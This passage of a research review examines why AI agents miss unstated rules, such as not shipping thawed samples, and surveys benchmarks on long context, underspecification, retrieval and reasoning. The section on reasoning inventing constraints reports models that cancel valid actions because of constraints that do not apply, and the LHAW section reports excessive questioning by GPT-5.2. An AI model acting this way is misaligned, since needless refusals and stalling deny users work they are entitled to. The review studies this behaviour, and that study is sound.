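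The models learned a rule as well from video as from text when the finished result made the rule visible, as with a text format or an arrangement of objects. When the rule was a hidden criterion, such as which items to select or which procedure to follow, they scored 4.5 to 9.6 points higher with text. The rule about thawed samples is closer to a hidden criterion, because a correctly packed box looks the same whether or not its contents have thawed.

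Identifying a rule was also easier than completing the task. On a smaller set of computer tasks with video rules, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 97.3% of multiple-choice questions about the rule before acting, but completed only 57.7% of the runs. Some runs failed for reasons unrelated to the rule, since many tasks are long workflows and the rule applies to only one part. GPT-6 Astra also failed about a quarter of all the computer tasks even when the rule was given in writing, so unstated rules can't explain every failure.

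Some of the other failures may occur because models default to the usual way of doing a task. In the number game 2048, models followed a rule to maximise the score far more often than a rule to keep the largest tile in a corner.

ICLWorld's main weakness as evidence for the sceptic is that the agents knew there was a rule to learn. The first message gave them both the goal and the video, and they could look at any frame as often as they liked. A closer equivalent to the freezer message would be one video among hundreds of unrelated recordings, with no sign that it mattered.

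### Requirements that nobody could infer

Agents miss some requirements because they have no way of knowing them. A request that leaves out necessary information is underspecified, and if the agent can't find that information elsewhere, it should ask. A benchmark that forbids questions may then fail a reasonable agent. In Implicit Intelligence, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter didn't let their agents ask the user anything, although they suggest measuring inference and questioning as separate skills. Their reviewers checked that an agent could discover the requirements, so this objection applies less to Implicit Intelligence than to DevIntent, where some hidden details were impossible to guess.

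In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied underspecification by removing details from tasks that agents could otherwise do. In one task, the agent has to colour a spreadsheet's header cells a particular shade of sky blue. If the request doesn't specify the shade, the agent can't work it out by reasoning. The researchers ran agents on each shortened request and classified the missing detail as critical if every attempt failed. They also gave some agents a tool for asking a simulated user who knew the missing detail.

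The clearest results come from 50 tool-use tasks with critical details missing. The five models passed 8% to 14% of these tasks in at least one of three attempts when they couldn't ask questions, and 52% to 76% when they could. The low scores partly reflect how the researchers selected the tasks, but the improvement shows that the agents could do the work once they had the information.

The type of missing information also mattered. In the full set of 100 tool-use tasks, models that didn't ask questions passed 75% to 92% of those missing background, such as the meaning of a term, but only 31% to 37% of those missing a constraint, such as a threshold or a date range. Only about 12 tasks had missing background, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The difference fits the idea that agents can often fill in general knowledge but not a user's particular choice.

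Models differed greatly in how often they asked. On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 97% of its attempts, and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its pass rate rose from 69% to 91%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked on those tasks. Pu and colleagues also used a language model to review the attempts that included questions. It found excessive questioning in 38% of those attempts by GPT-5.2.

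How often an agent asks questions also depends on how the prompt describes the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when the prompt described a user waiting to answer, but only 124 when the prompt described a busy executive. When it asked fewer questions, it also recovered less of the score it had lost.

An agent can ask for a missing detail only if it realises the detail is missing. In a test of one model on office tasks, replacing details with vague wording, such as "an appropriate color", lowered the pass rate more than deleting them. Pu and colleagues suggest that vague wording leads agents to make confident guesses, whereas a missing detail may be easier to notice. When models interviewed users in *ReqElicitGym* (2026), the models uncovered some unstated requirements about content and interaction, but almost none about visual style.

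The freezer message poses the same difficulty. Asking "Have these samples stayed frozen?" would help, but an agent that thought to ask this could also search the archive for the answer. The researcher who requested the shipment may not even know about the freezer. Underspecification therefore explains some benchmark failures, but it doesn't excuse an agent that misses information it already has.

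### Does stating a rule still help?

Agents break many written rules, but they may still fail more often when a rule is unstated. Testing this requires comparing full and partial instructions on the same task, as TiGanEval does. Its frontier models failed some tasks even when the instruction stated every requirement, but they failed far more when it left some out.

Two studies of agents' replies both found that stating the requirements helps. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, spelling out the required content had a large benefit for GPT-6 Astra, and Claude and Gemini models showed the same pattern. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* found a smaller benefit, but stating the requirements lowered the failure rate in seven of eight models, with the largest drop, from 0.72 to 0.53, for Claude Opus 5.

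In all three studies, the written requirements were in the instruction itself or in a message about the reply. In HANDBOOK.md, the rules are in a long document that the request doesn't quote. Writing a rule into a handbook may therefore help much less than putting it in the request. Gamage reports that repeating the formatting rules during the conversation restores compliance, which suggests that a written rule works better when it is close to the decision. To separate the effect of writing a rule down from the effect of its position, researchers would need to give agents the same task with the rule in the request, deep in a handbook, or nowhere.

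A written rule can also leave part of the problem implicit. Given the rule "Never ship samples that have thawed", the laboratory agent wouldn't have to infer that thawed samples are unusable. But it would still have to discover that these samples had thawed, and the rule doesn't mention freezers or checking for faults. An instruction to check for freezer failures before every shipment would be much more useful, because it specifies what to do and when. But somebody in the laboratory would have to foresee the problem to write that instruction.

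## Does the failure remain when the rule is handed to the agent?

Suppose somebody gives the laboratory agent the freezer message along with the shipping request. If the retriever caused the failure, the agent should stop the shipment, however much other text there is. If attention caused it, the agent should stop the shipment only when there is little other text. If the agent doesn't work out consequences, it will ship the samples even when there is little other text, unless someone adds that they are spoiled. A strong enough habit could make it ship them even after being told they are spoiled.

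| Cause of the failure | Message in a long context | Message in a short context | Short context, and someone adds that the samples are spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Attention | Ships | Stops | Stops |
| Inference | Ships | Ships | Stops |
| Habit | Ships | Ships | May still ship |

The sceptic predicts that if a written ban on shipping thawed samples appeared in the same place as the freezer message, agents would overlook it about as often as they overlook the message.

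In an oracle condition, researchers give the model exactly the passages it needs. This removes the need to search, but it usually also shortens the context, and an agent that receives only three messages, one of them about a freezer, can guess that the freezer matters. Oracle conditions therefore tend to exaggerate how much a better retriever would help.

Earlier results are mixed. GPT-4o did far better on Locomo-Plus once T-Mem selected its passages, but agents in τ-Knowledge still failed most tasks when given exactly the right documents. These results are compatible because Locomo-Plus usually requires one short inference, while τ-Knowledge tasks require many documents and tool calls.

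### Clues in the background of photos and recordings

In *CUE-Mem*, from September 2026, supplying the evidence roughly doubled the scores. The benchmark has 20 fictional users with about 32 conversations each, spread over a year. The users send photos and voice messages, and some facts about them appear only in the background. One user's photos show the same dog-eared design magazine in five conversations about other things, such as cats and route planning. The same user's voice messages are about curtains and bookshelves, but chopping and frying sounds in the background reveal a habit of cooking at home.

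To build these cues, a language model wrote a profile of each user and selected which facts would stay implicit. The model that wrote the conversations received those facts as a list of things nobody could mention. An image generator put the object that served as a cue at the edge of the photo, and the researchers mixed sound cues in behind the speech. Each implicit preference appears in at least three conversations, because a single cue, such as one yoga mat, is weak evidence of a preference. Automatic checks removed 42.8% of the samples, and human reviewers removed 22.1% of the rest.

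Most memory systems store only text, so GPT-5.4 described the photos and Gemini 3.1 Pro described the recordings. The models then answered four-option multiple-choice questions. The table compares implicit facts with explicit ones, which the user states or shows in the foreground.

| What the model received | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, implicit | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, explicit | GPT-5.4-mini, implicit | GPT-5.4-mini, explicit |
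|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 25.7% | 30.0% | 27.7% | 29.3% |
| Best memory system | 38.5% | 76.9% | 41.9% | 74.8% |
| Written evidence | 80.8% | 85.0% | 78.4% | 83.4% |

The researchers attribute the failure to both poor preservation and poor retrieval of the cues, but from their data, preservation appears to be the larger problem. One system skips the selection step and passes on the stored history in order. With Qwen, it scored 38.3% on implicit facts, only 4.6 points more than a simple retriever. Many cues were already missing because the descriptions of the photos and recordings had left them out.

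The researchers also varied how detailed the photo descriptions were. On implicit questions about people, pets and objects, the full history scored 16.2% with brief descriptions and 65.2% with detailed ones. The retriever scored 9.2% and 41.5%. Even with detailed descriptions, using the retriever instead of the full history lowered the score by about 24 points, but adding detail to the full history raised it by 49. The laboratory agent would have the same problem if its summary of that Monday mentioned only the invoices and the door.

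More detail also had a drawback on questions that the history doesn't answer, which the model should decline. When the tempting wrong answer came from an implicit cue, detailed descriptions lowered the average rate of correct refusals from 82.0% to 67.6%, with models also using the extra clues where they didn't apply.

#### What the oracle removed

The written evidence in *CUE-Mem* is the text the researchers used to generate the photo or sound. For the cooking sounds, this text explicitly describes somebody chopping and frying. With the oracle, the model therefore doesn't have to find the evidence or notice what is happening in it, so better search can't explain all of the jump from about 40% to 80%.

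In a second oracle condition, the models received the right conversations with the original photos and recordings, which is closer to handing the agent the freezer message. On implicit facts, Qwen3-Omni's score fell from 81.5% when it got the same conversations as text to 65.8% with the originals, and MiniCPM-o's fell from 77.9% to 43.9%. People who saw and heard the originals scored 87.9%, so the clues were clear enough. Qwen3-Omni also scored 87.0% on explicit facts with the originals, so it could handle photos and recordings when the fact was in the foreground.

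Supplying the right conversation therefore helped less when the model still had to notice the clue. Either weak inference or weak image and sound recognition could explain this. Qwen3-Omni scored 84.4% on objects, people and pets, but only 53.5% on habits, some of which depend on sounds.

#### The remaining fifth

Even with written evidence, the models got about a fifth of the implicit questions wrong. Qwen3.6 correctly answered 93.8% of the questions about objects, people and pets, 81.2% of those about habits and 67.3% of those that asked for a recommendation. In one recommendation question, the model has to suggest a new activity for a user whose photos repeatedly show yoga equipment. The right answer is gentle muscle release, and the wrong ones include a group fitness class. To answer correctly, the model has to infer what the equipment implies, so the errors fit the third explanation.

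The right answer is also debatable, since someone who owns a yoga mat might well enjoy a class. Three people given the same written evidence chose the official answer 76.8% of the time on the implicit recommendation questions and 86.5% of the time across all three kinds of question. If people and models get the same questions wrong, unclear questions account for well over half of the models' remaining errors.

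### Finding or reading?

Banerjee and colleagues adapted NoLiMa so that models must cite their evidence, and they conclude that the bottleneck is retrieval, not reading. Their evidence comes mainly from two other tests in the same study, which use questions about news articles and research papers.

Each news question requires two to four facts from different articles. When a retriever searched 609 articles, its top ten passages contained at least one necessary fact for 82% of questions, but every necessary fact for only 19%. On a sample of 50 questions, GPT-5 answered 60% correctly when given ten retrieved passages and 86% when given all the necessary articles mixed with 20 irrelevant ones, about 58,000 tokens in total. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 48% to 82%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 44% to 78%.

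The second condition was easier partly because the researchers had narrowed 609 articles to a couple of dozen. The models could evidently read a long context and combine facts from it, but they were worse at showing where the facts came from. With the right articles in its context, GPT-5 both answered correctly and cited every necessary line for only 28% of the questions.

The NoLiMa part uses no retriever, and the needle is always in the context. The needle might be a statement that Stuart has been vegan for years. The one-hop question asks who can't eat fish-based meals, and the two-hop question asks who can't eat brandade, a dish of salted cod. The table shows how many of 16 questions each of four models answered correctly when it didn't have to cite anything.

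| Model | One hop, 10,000 characters | One hop, 1 million | Two hops, 10,000 | Two hops, 200,000 | Two hops, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 15 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 16 | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 16 | 16 | 10 | 6 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the clearest result. In a text of a million characters, it always found the right person when the question mentioned fish or milk. In 10,000 characters, it answered every two-hop question correctly, so it could link brandade to its ingredients. It failed only on two-hop questions in the long text. Only the second explanation predicts this, because a retrieval failure would also have affected the questions that mentioned fish or milk, and an inability to draw the inference would also have appeared in the short text.

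GPT-5 hardly shows the pattern, and Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better on two-hop questions in longer texts. Each cell has 16 questions, so a difference of two or three questions means little.

In another version, the researchers also added a sentence to the text with the missing knowledge, that brandade is a fish-based dish. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash cited both sentences at least 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the needle 64.6% of the time and the sentence about brandade 21.4% of the time. It may not have overlooked the sentence about brandade, since a model that already knows what brandade is doesn't need it.

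The researchers then replaced the added sentence with a false one, such as a claim that falafel contains minced lamb, and asked about that food. Average accuracy fell only from 76.2% to 69.2%. Most models apparently followed the text over what they had learned in training, which is some evidence against the fourth explanation. However, they may have named the vegan simply because nobody else in the text had a notable diet.

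Even when a model is given the evidence, its accuracy depends on where that evidence appears. Banerjee and colleagues gave four models retrieved passages that included the needle, then reordered the same passages so that those another model judged most relevant came first. Accuracy rose in 15 of 20 comparisons and fell in two, although each comparison had only eight questions.

So the study does attribute most of the failure to trouble finding information, but the model still has to do some of that finding after the passage is in its context. Unlike the shipping request, all the study's questions also specify what to find.

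### Labels for passages

Labeling passages with their topic is a simple way to make them easier to find. Banerjee and colleagues tested a similar method on 200 questions about research papers. Each question identified a paper by an author's name or by two or three words of its title, but the paragraphs in the archive often contained neither. They added the paper's title to every paragraph before computing its embedding. The share of questions for which the top ten passages included all the evidence rose from 43.5% to 61.0%.

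The labels changed only the ranking, because the models that wrote the answers saw the paper's title above each passage either way. On questions that had an answer, their replies improved by 0.03 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. All five models scored another 0.04 to 0.15 higher when given eleven complete papers, including the right one. The labels probably helped most with questions that quoted a title, since a title doesn't contain the author's name.

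Labels help when they match something in the request. If somebody labelled the freezer message "equipment", a search about March samples would still miss it. The label "sample storage" would work better, but whoever wrote it would have needed to connect the freezer with the samples in advance. T-Mem's triggers do the same job, and they are also limited by the need to foresee such connections.

### When the model can recite the evidence

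*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (October 2025) most directly challenges the search explanation. The researchers took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, put the facts at the start and the question at the end, and filled the space between with essays. In a separate test, they asked the models to recite the problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, about as many as without the filler, but its accuracy in solving the problems fell by 24.2%.

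The essays might have distracted the models, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. With 30,000 spaces, Llama still lost 48 points on a task that only required adding three numbers from a list, and Mistral 7B lost 30 points on school mathematics. The researchers then masked the filler so the models could attend only to the facts and the question. The table shows accuracy with no filler and with 30,000 masked tokens.

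| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0% → 47.0% | 66.0% → 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% → 66.5% | 64.5% → 49.4% |
| General knowledge | 62.8% → 41.7% | 53.8% → 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% → 7.3% | 34.8% → 26.9% |

Distance is the likely cause of these losses, since masking rules out dilution. Masking removes the n irrelevant tokens from the sum in e^d / (e^d + n), so the facts face no more competition than in a short text. But the masked tokens still take up positions, so the question is 30,000 positions away from the facts. Zhang and colleagues also blamed distance when they adjusted positions in NoLiMa.

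In another test, the researchers put the blank spaces first, then the facts, then the question. Even with the facts right next to the question, accuracy fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. The models could attend to the spaces in this test, so some competition for attention remained.

The paper attributes the losses to length alone, but each test leaves one other cause in place. When the filler is masked, the facts are still far from the question, and when the facts are moved, the filler still competes for attention. The paper reports no test that both masks the filler and puts it before the facts. Both models use rotary position embedding, in which position affects attention only through the distance between tokens, so in that test the model's calculation should be nearly the same as for the short problem, and the losses should almost disappear.

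"Perfect retrieval" also overstates the result. A request to recite the problem tells the model exactly which text to look for. Success shows that the model can find the facts when asked, but not that it finds them while solving the problem.

The losses also varied widely between models. The abstract gives a range of 13.9% to 85% across all five models. With 30,000 blank spaces, Claude's accuracy on general knowledge fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so Claude may often have given no usable answer. GPT-4o lost only 7.0 points on school mathematics, 3.1 on programming, 1.0 on general knowledge and nothing on the sums. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on school mathematics.

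#### Restating the evidence

If length causes the failure, shortening the text should restore accuracy. The researchers had the model copy out the relevant facts, then solve the problem in a fresh context containing only the copy. On school math problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays added, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Mistral scored 70.6% on the original short problems, so the method recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. GPT-4o had less accuracy to recover, and gained at most 4 points on two sets of questions about documents.

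The method's weakness for the laboratory agent is that the model has to choose what to copy before it starts the task. Asked for everything relevant to the March shipment, it would probably copy the messages about rack four and the courier, and the fresh context would then lack the freezer message. Restating the evidence helps a model use what it has already recognised as relevant, so it helps with attention and distance but not with recognising that the freezer matters.

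### Longer contexts in real agent work

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, February 2026) tests whether length also hurts agents that collect their own information. It has 15 tasks in simulated versions of services such as email, calendars and databases. In one task, the agent gathers the dates of final exams from course pages and emails and enters them in a spreadsheet, sorted by starting time. The researchers keep the instruction the same while adding courses, announcements and irrelevant messages. They measure the size of the resulting environment by the number of tokens an agent would read if it opened everything it needed.

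| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

The drop supports the sceptic because the instructions state what the agent has to do, and agents still fail when there is a lot to read. Zeng and colleagues report that agents forgot earlier instructions in long runs and changed details when they wrote down the results. Most agents also stopped looking, making hardly any more tool calls beyond 96,000 tokens although the amount of material kept growing. An agent that gives up early will miss a freezer message even if it would have understood it.

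However, more text often means more work. An agent with 32 times as many courses has 32 times as many chances to get a date wrong, and one wrong date fails the task. If Claude Opus 4.5 had a 96% chance of handling each 8,000 tokens correctly, it would handle 256,000 tokens without a mistake only 27% of the time. Its context also holds only 200,000 tokens, so it lost the earliest material in the longest version. These two effects could account for most of its decline. The calculation is too simple, because it predicts almost no successes for GPT-5.2 at 256,000 tokens, yet GPT-5.2 completed 21.3% of the tasks. Still, the benchmark can't separate the effect of length from the effect of extra work.

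### Separating sources of difficulty

To vary difficulty without adding text, Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, used much simpler tasks. The model receives a list of random words, about 128,000 tokens long, and has to find five consecutive words that meet a condition. The benchmark, from July 2026, changes one feature at a time:

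- the condition, which concerns each word separately (does it contain certain letters?) or neighbouring words (are they in alphabetical order?)
- the number of near misses, such as a run in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair
- the number of words, with shorter words to keep the number of tokens the same
- the question, which asks for one matching run or for all of them
- the arrangement, with the near misses in one place or scattered through the list

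Models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on several basic versions, but accuracy fell sharply as the tasks got harder. Comparing neighbouring words was harder than checking words separately. In one test, the list contained only one matching run, so "find one" and "find all" had the same answer. Most models still did much worse when asked to find all, though Claude Opus 4.6 did better.

Length can't explain that drop, because the text was the same, and neither can an unstated rule, because the question gave the full condition. A model has to check the entire list to be sure it has found all the runs. Similarly, the laboratory agent can safely ship the samples only if none of the messages gives a reason not to, and it can't establish that if it stops searching at the first relevant message.

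### The experiment that is missing

Each of these studies varies one or two of the factors that differ between the date rule and the freezer rule. TiGanEval states a requirement or leaves it out, NoLiMa changes the wording and the length, and LOCA-bench changes the amount of material. None of them varies all three factors within a single agent task: whether the rule is stated, how far away it is, and how it is worded.

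The laboratory story could serve as such a task. The request would always be to prepare Thursday's shipment of the March samples, in a laboratory with only one freezer. The archive would contain one of four messages:

| | Shares words with the request | Shares no words with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule stated | "The March samples have thawed. Cancel any shipment of them." | "The freezer was off all weekend. Don't send out anything that was in it." |
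| Rule unstated | "The March samples were in the freezer while it was off all weekend." | "The freezer was off all weekend, but it's running again this morning." |

Each message would appear either just before the request or 100,000 tokens earlier, which makes eight versions. The total amount of text would stay the same, so only the distance would change. A control message would report that the freezer was off for two minutes. The agent should then ship the samples, so an agent that cancels every shipment would fail.

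If agents fail to draw inferences, they should do better with the stated rules even when the message comes just before the request. If the problem is attention to repeated words, the wording should matter far more when the message is far from the request than when it is close. If habit is the cause, agents should sometimes ship the samples even when the message before the request tells them to cancel. If the sceptic is right, distance and wording should matter, but stating the rule should make little difference. To test the search explanation, researchers would run every test twice, once with the whole archive in the context and once with a retriever. If wording matters only with the retriever, the failure comes from search.

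The experiment would be practical, needing about 770 runs to test all three factors. Detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 60%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, takes about 385 runs on each side of a comparison, and every run counts towards all three comparisons. Testing whether wording matters 10 points more at a distance than nearby would take about four times as many runs in total. The runs should cover dozens of different stories, because an agent might succeed in a story about freezers only because it knows a lot about them.

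## Do longer reasoning and newer models close the gap?

Newer models should miss fewer implicit rules if the failure comes from training or from poor use of the context, but they will keep making mistakes such as shipping thawed samples if it comes from a fixed limit of transformers. The proof that attention must eventually spread out doesn't settle which is true, so the evidence has to come from experiments with longer reasoning, better scaffolds and newer models.

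### Spelling out the task before answering

In February 2026, Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times with each of six system prompts (the standing instructions a model reads before the user's message). Some prompts told the model to use STAR, a method for answering interview questions in which the speaker describes the situation, task, action and result. Others included facts about the user, such as that her car was parked in the driveway.

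| Added to the question | Replies recommending driving |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and facts | 19 of 20 |
| Role, STAR, facts and retrieved background | 20 of 20 |

Making the model spell out the task helped much more than telling it where the car was. With the role and STAR alone, the model described the task as being about the car, such as getting it to the car wash, in all 17 correct replies, and as being about the person in the three wrong ones. Once the model has written that the car must get to the car wash, the rule is in its context in plain words. Jo also credits the facts with 10 percentage points and the background with 5, but those are differences of two replies and one, which could easily be chance.

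The March follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), found a less encouraging result with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the same ten-line STAR prompt, the model recommended driving in all 20 trials and in all 100 trials of a repeat. Jo then tested a 60-line prompt that contains the same STAR instructions, taken from InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews. The model never recommended driving when this prompt included one candidate's profile, and did so in 30% of trials when it included another's.

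Jo argues that the long prompt makes the model answer before it reasons. The prompt includes instructions to "lead with specifics" and keep most answers to 30 to 60 words. In a separate manual test, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the STAR steps, noticed that the car had to be there and finally recommended driving. A model writes its reply from start to finish, so later reasoning can contradict the answer but can't improve it. A laboratory agent has the same problem if it books the courier before it thinks about the samples.

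The order of answer and reasoning may not be the whole cause, because the long prompt also gives the model the role of a job candidate, fills the context with interview material and limits the length of replies. Jo changed all of this at once and didn't test the prompt without the answer-first instructions. The follow-up also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so it can't show how much of the 100% was due to STAR. With the second profile, only two of the six replies that recommended driving mentioned that the car had to be there. Another five mentioned it but didn't clearly recommend driving.

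Both studies use one question and one family of models. The question has only one right answer, so a prompt that merely nudged the model towards "drive" would get a perfect score. Neither study tests a case where walking makes sense, such as buying a gift card at the car wash.

### Reasoning can invent constraints

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, included that kind of control. They reused the scenarios of CORE-100, with and without the unstated constraint, and measured a model's bias towards caution:

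bias = accuracy when the constraint applies − accuracy when it doesn't

Ten models were each given four kinds of prompt, such as an instruction to reason step by step or to list the preconditions first. Averaged over the models, these prompts raised accuracy by only 1 to 4 points when the constraint applied, while the bias rose by 44 to 47 points. Accuracy must therefore have fallen by 40 points or more when the constraint didn't apply. The prompts made models mention preconditions more often, whether or not they mattered.

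The built-in thinking modes of four models had a similar effect. With a budget of 256 tokens, the bias of Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.28 to 0.85 and that of GPT-5.4 from 0.03 to 0.57. Increasing the budget to 16,384 tokens changed the bias by at most 0.05.

These figures are doubtful. A bias of 0.85 means Claude Opus 4.6 was right at most 15% of the time when there was no constraint, far worse than choosing between the two actions at random. In *The Model Says Walk*, the same model wrongly applied a missing constraint in only 18% of cases. Such a large jump at 256 tokens, followed by almost no change, suggests that the prompt or the scoring may have changed along with the amount of reasoning. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. A laboratory agent told to list preconditions would probably consider the samples' condition, but it might then cancel shipments of good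 samples too.

The same study gives some reason to think training could help. A simple classifier used the internal state of two open models to identify whether the constraint applied, with 94.5% and 88.0% accuracy. The two versions of a scenario differ in wording, so the classifier may partly have relied on those differences. But if the models do represent the constraint, learning to use it should be easier than learning it from scratch. When Li and colleagues copied the internal state from a prompt that stated the constraint into one that didn't, the odds of the right answer rose about 600-fold in Qwen3-14B. They hardly changed in GPT-OSS-20B, so the same fix may not work for every model.

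Reasoning helps more reliably when the question states what to decide. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested models on about 11,000 multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and thinking first raised the accuracy of three open models by six to nine points. But extended thinking made almost no difference on Implicit Intelligence, where agents had to discover what to check. On NoLiMa, a few sentences of reasoning recovered little of the accuracy Llama 3.3 70B lost on long texts.

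### An agent that forms hypotheses

An agent can also reason about what went wrong. In *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (May 2026), Chen and colleagues split the work between an actor, which chooses each action, and a thinker, which reads the whole history every six steps. The thinker summarises the progress, suggests a hidden rule that could explain the recent failures and proposes a new plan. The actor reads this text before continuing. For example, after several replies of "Nothing happened", the thinker might suggest that the agent has to put down one object before it can pick up another.

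A hypothesis is difficult to score directly, so the researchers rewarded the thinker when the actor made progress after reading the hypothesis. They kept only one thinking step in each training run because sharing one reward among many steps made training unstable. The trained thinker has seven billion parameters. The table shows average progress on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Environment | Llama 3 8B alone | With trained thinker | Qwen2.5-7B alone | With trained thinker |
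|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 32.2 | 63.5 | 80.0 | 95.0 |
| Science experiments | 20.3 | 55.4 | 39.8 | 72.7 |
| Instructions in a grid world | 42.4 | 58.2 | 50.2 | 63.1 |
| Text adventures | 14.2 | 26.3 | 9.0 | 19.9 |
| Planning puzzles | 29.9 | 30.1 | 25.4 | 20.9 |

The thinker raised average scores across all five environments by 19 points for Llama and 13 for Qwen. But its training tasks came from the household and science environments, so it may have learned their rules in training instead of working them out from feedback. The average gains were 33 points for Llama and 24 for Qwen in those two environments, but only 9 and 6 in the other three, and Qwen got worse at the planning puzzles. The smaller gains are the better estimate of how much forming hypotheses helps in an unfamiliar setting.

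Adding a thinker isn't enough if its hypotheses are poor. When an untrained Qwen2.5-7B served as its own thinker, its overall average rose by 4.5 points, but the share of household tasks it completed fell from 69% to 57%. Qwen2.5-72B, which is about ten times as large, averaged 68.4 without a thinker, compared with 54.3 for the small model with a trained thinker. The experiments tested thinkers only with small actors, so they don't show how much a thinker would help a leading agent.

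The method takes only about 1.4 times as long as the actor alone. Making five attempts and keeping the best took 5.0 times as long and scored 66.3, compared with 55.5 for the thinker in the same comparison. But in the laboratory, an agent can't try again after shipping a box, because it can't take the box back.

An agent that reasons longer also needs a sign that something is wrong. Longer reasoning could help if a booking form kept rejecting frozen shipments that lack a temperature log. In the freezer story, there is no such sign until the recipient opens the box.

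### Searching the context by program

An agent can process a long context in pieces. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the text as a variable in a programming environment. At first, the main model receives little more than the text's length and opening words. It writes code to search or split the text, and the code can call another model instance on each piece. The code stores the results in more variables, which the main model can combine without reading everything itself.

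This matters for latent links because finding them requires judging meaning, and code alone can only match words. A program could call a model on each message in the laboratory's archive to judge whether it could affect stored samples. Each call would involve a short text, with little competing for the model's attention.

The closest published test is OOLONG, in which a model has to sort thousands of short, unlabeled questions into categories and then answer a question about the totals. In a harder version, the question is about pairs of entries. The table shows GPT-5's scores out of 100, with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the separate calls.

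| Method | OOLONG, 131,000 tokens | Pairs, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything at once | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Program without calls to a model | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Program with calls to a model | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Program with up to three levels of calls | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On OOLONG, the program helped only when it could call a model. Without those calls, another model, Qwen3-Coder, had to rely on keywords instead. *Better Call Grep* (2026) similarly describes implicit dependencies in code as a fundamental limitation of keyword search.

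Researchers at Apple repeated the experiment, and their results make the advantage less certain. In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 scored 53.0 on OOLONG with recursive calls and 50.5 without them, a difference of 2.5 points compared with 20 in the original experiment. The test has only 50 tasks, so chance could explain much of the disagreement between the two experiments. Recursion also tended to do worse than ordinary reading when the text was well within the model's context limit. It helped more with code and structured data than with documents and past conversations, which are closer to the laboratory's messages.

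More levels of recursion can create new errors. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek v3.2 spent over 12 minutes on one OOLONG question and never gave the answer in the required form. In another case, the model used nuclear physics constants from its training instead of searching the text.

Searching its history with code works well for an agent that knows the history contains something useful. *PRO-LONG* (2026) gives a coding agent a log of its own moves in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player knows it has to discover. The agent came within two to four points of the best earlier system while using about a fifth of the tokens.

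### How splitting can hide a clue

Suppose one part of the archive contains the message about the broken freezer, and another contains a note that the March samples are in that freezer. A separate sub-agent reads each part and reports anything relevant to the shipment. The first sees a broken freezer with no apparent connection to the request, and the second sees an ordinary storage note. Both could reasonably report nothing, leaving the main agent with neither fact.

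Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, describe this loss with a product:

share of the ideal score kept = ρ(task) × ρ(combining) × ρ(reading)

The first factor is the share that would survive if every sub-agent wrote the best possible report in the required format and an ideal manager combined the reports. The second covers mistakes by the actual manager, and the third covers mistakes by the sub-agents. If the format allows only messages that mention the March samples, even the best possible report will omit the freezer. The first factor is then close to zero, and better models can't make up for it.

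In experiments on texts of 128,000 tokens, splitting the text usually helped models answer questions about documents, write summaries and find numbers in a list. It failed when models had to work out the name of a masked character from a long script, because the evidence came from relationships across the whole text. Overlapping neighbouring pieces by 1,000 tokens made little difference on the tasks tested. The models were from 2024, but the loss in the first factor doesn't depend on the model.

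Better instructions can reduce that loss. To find the second-smallest number in a long list, the system asked each sub-agent for its two smallest numbers, since the smallest alone wouldn't be enough. The equivalent in the laboratory would be to ask for anything that could affect stored material, but whoever writes that instruction must already have thought of storage as a possible problem.

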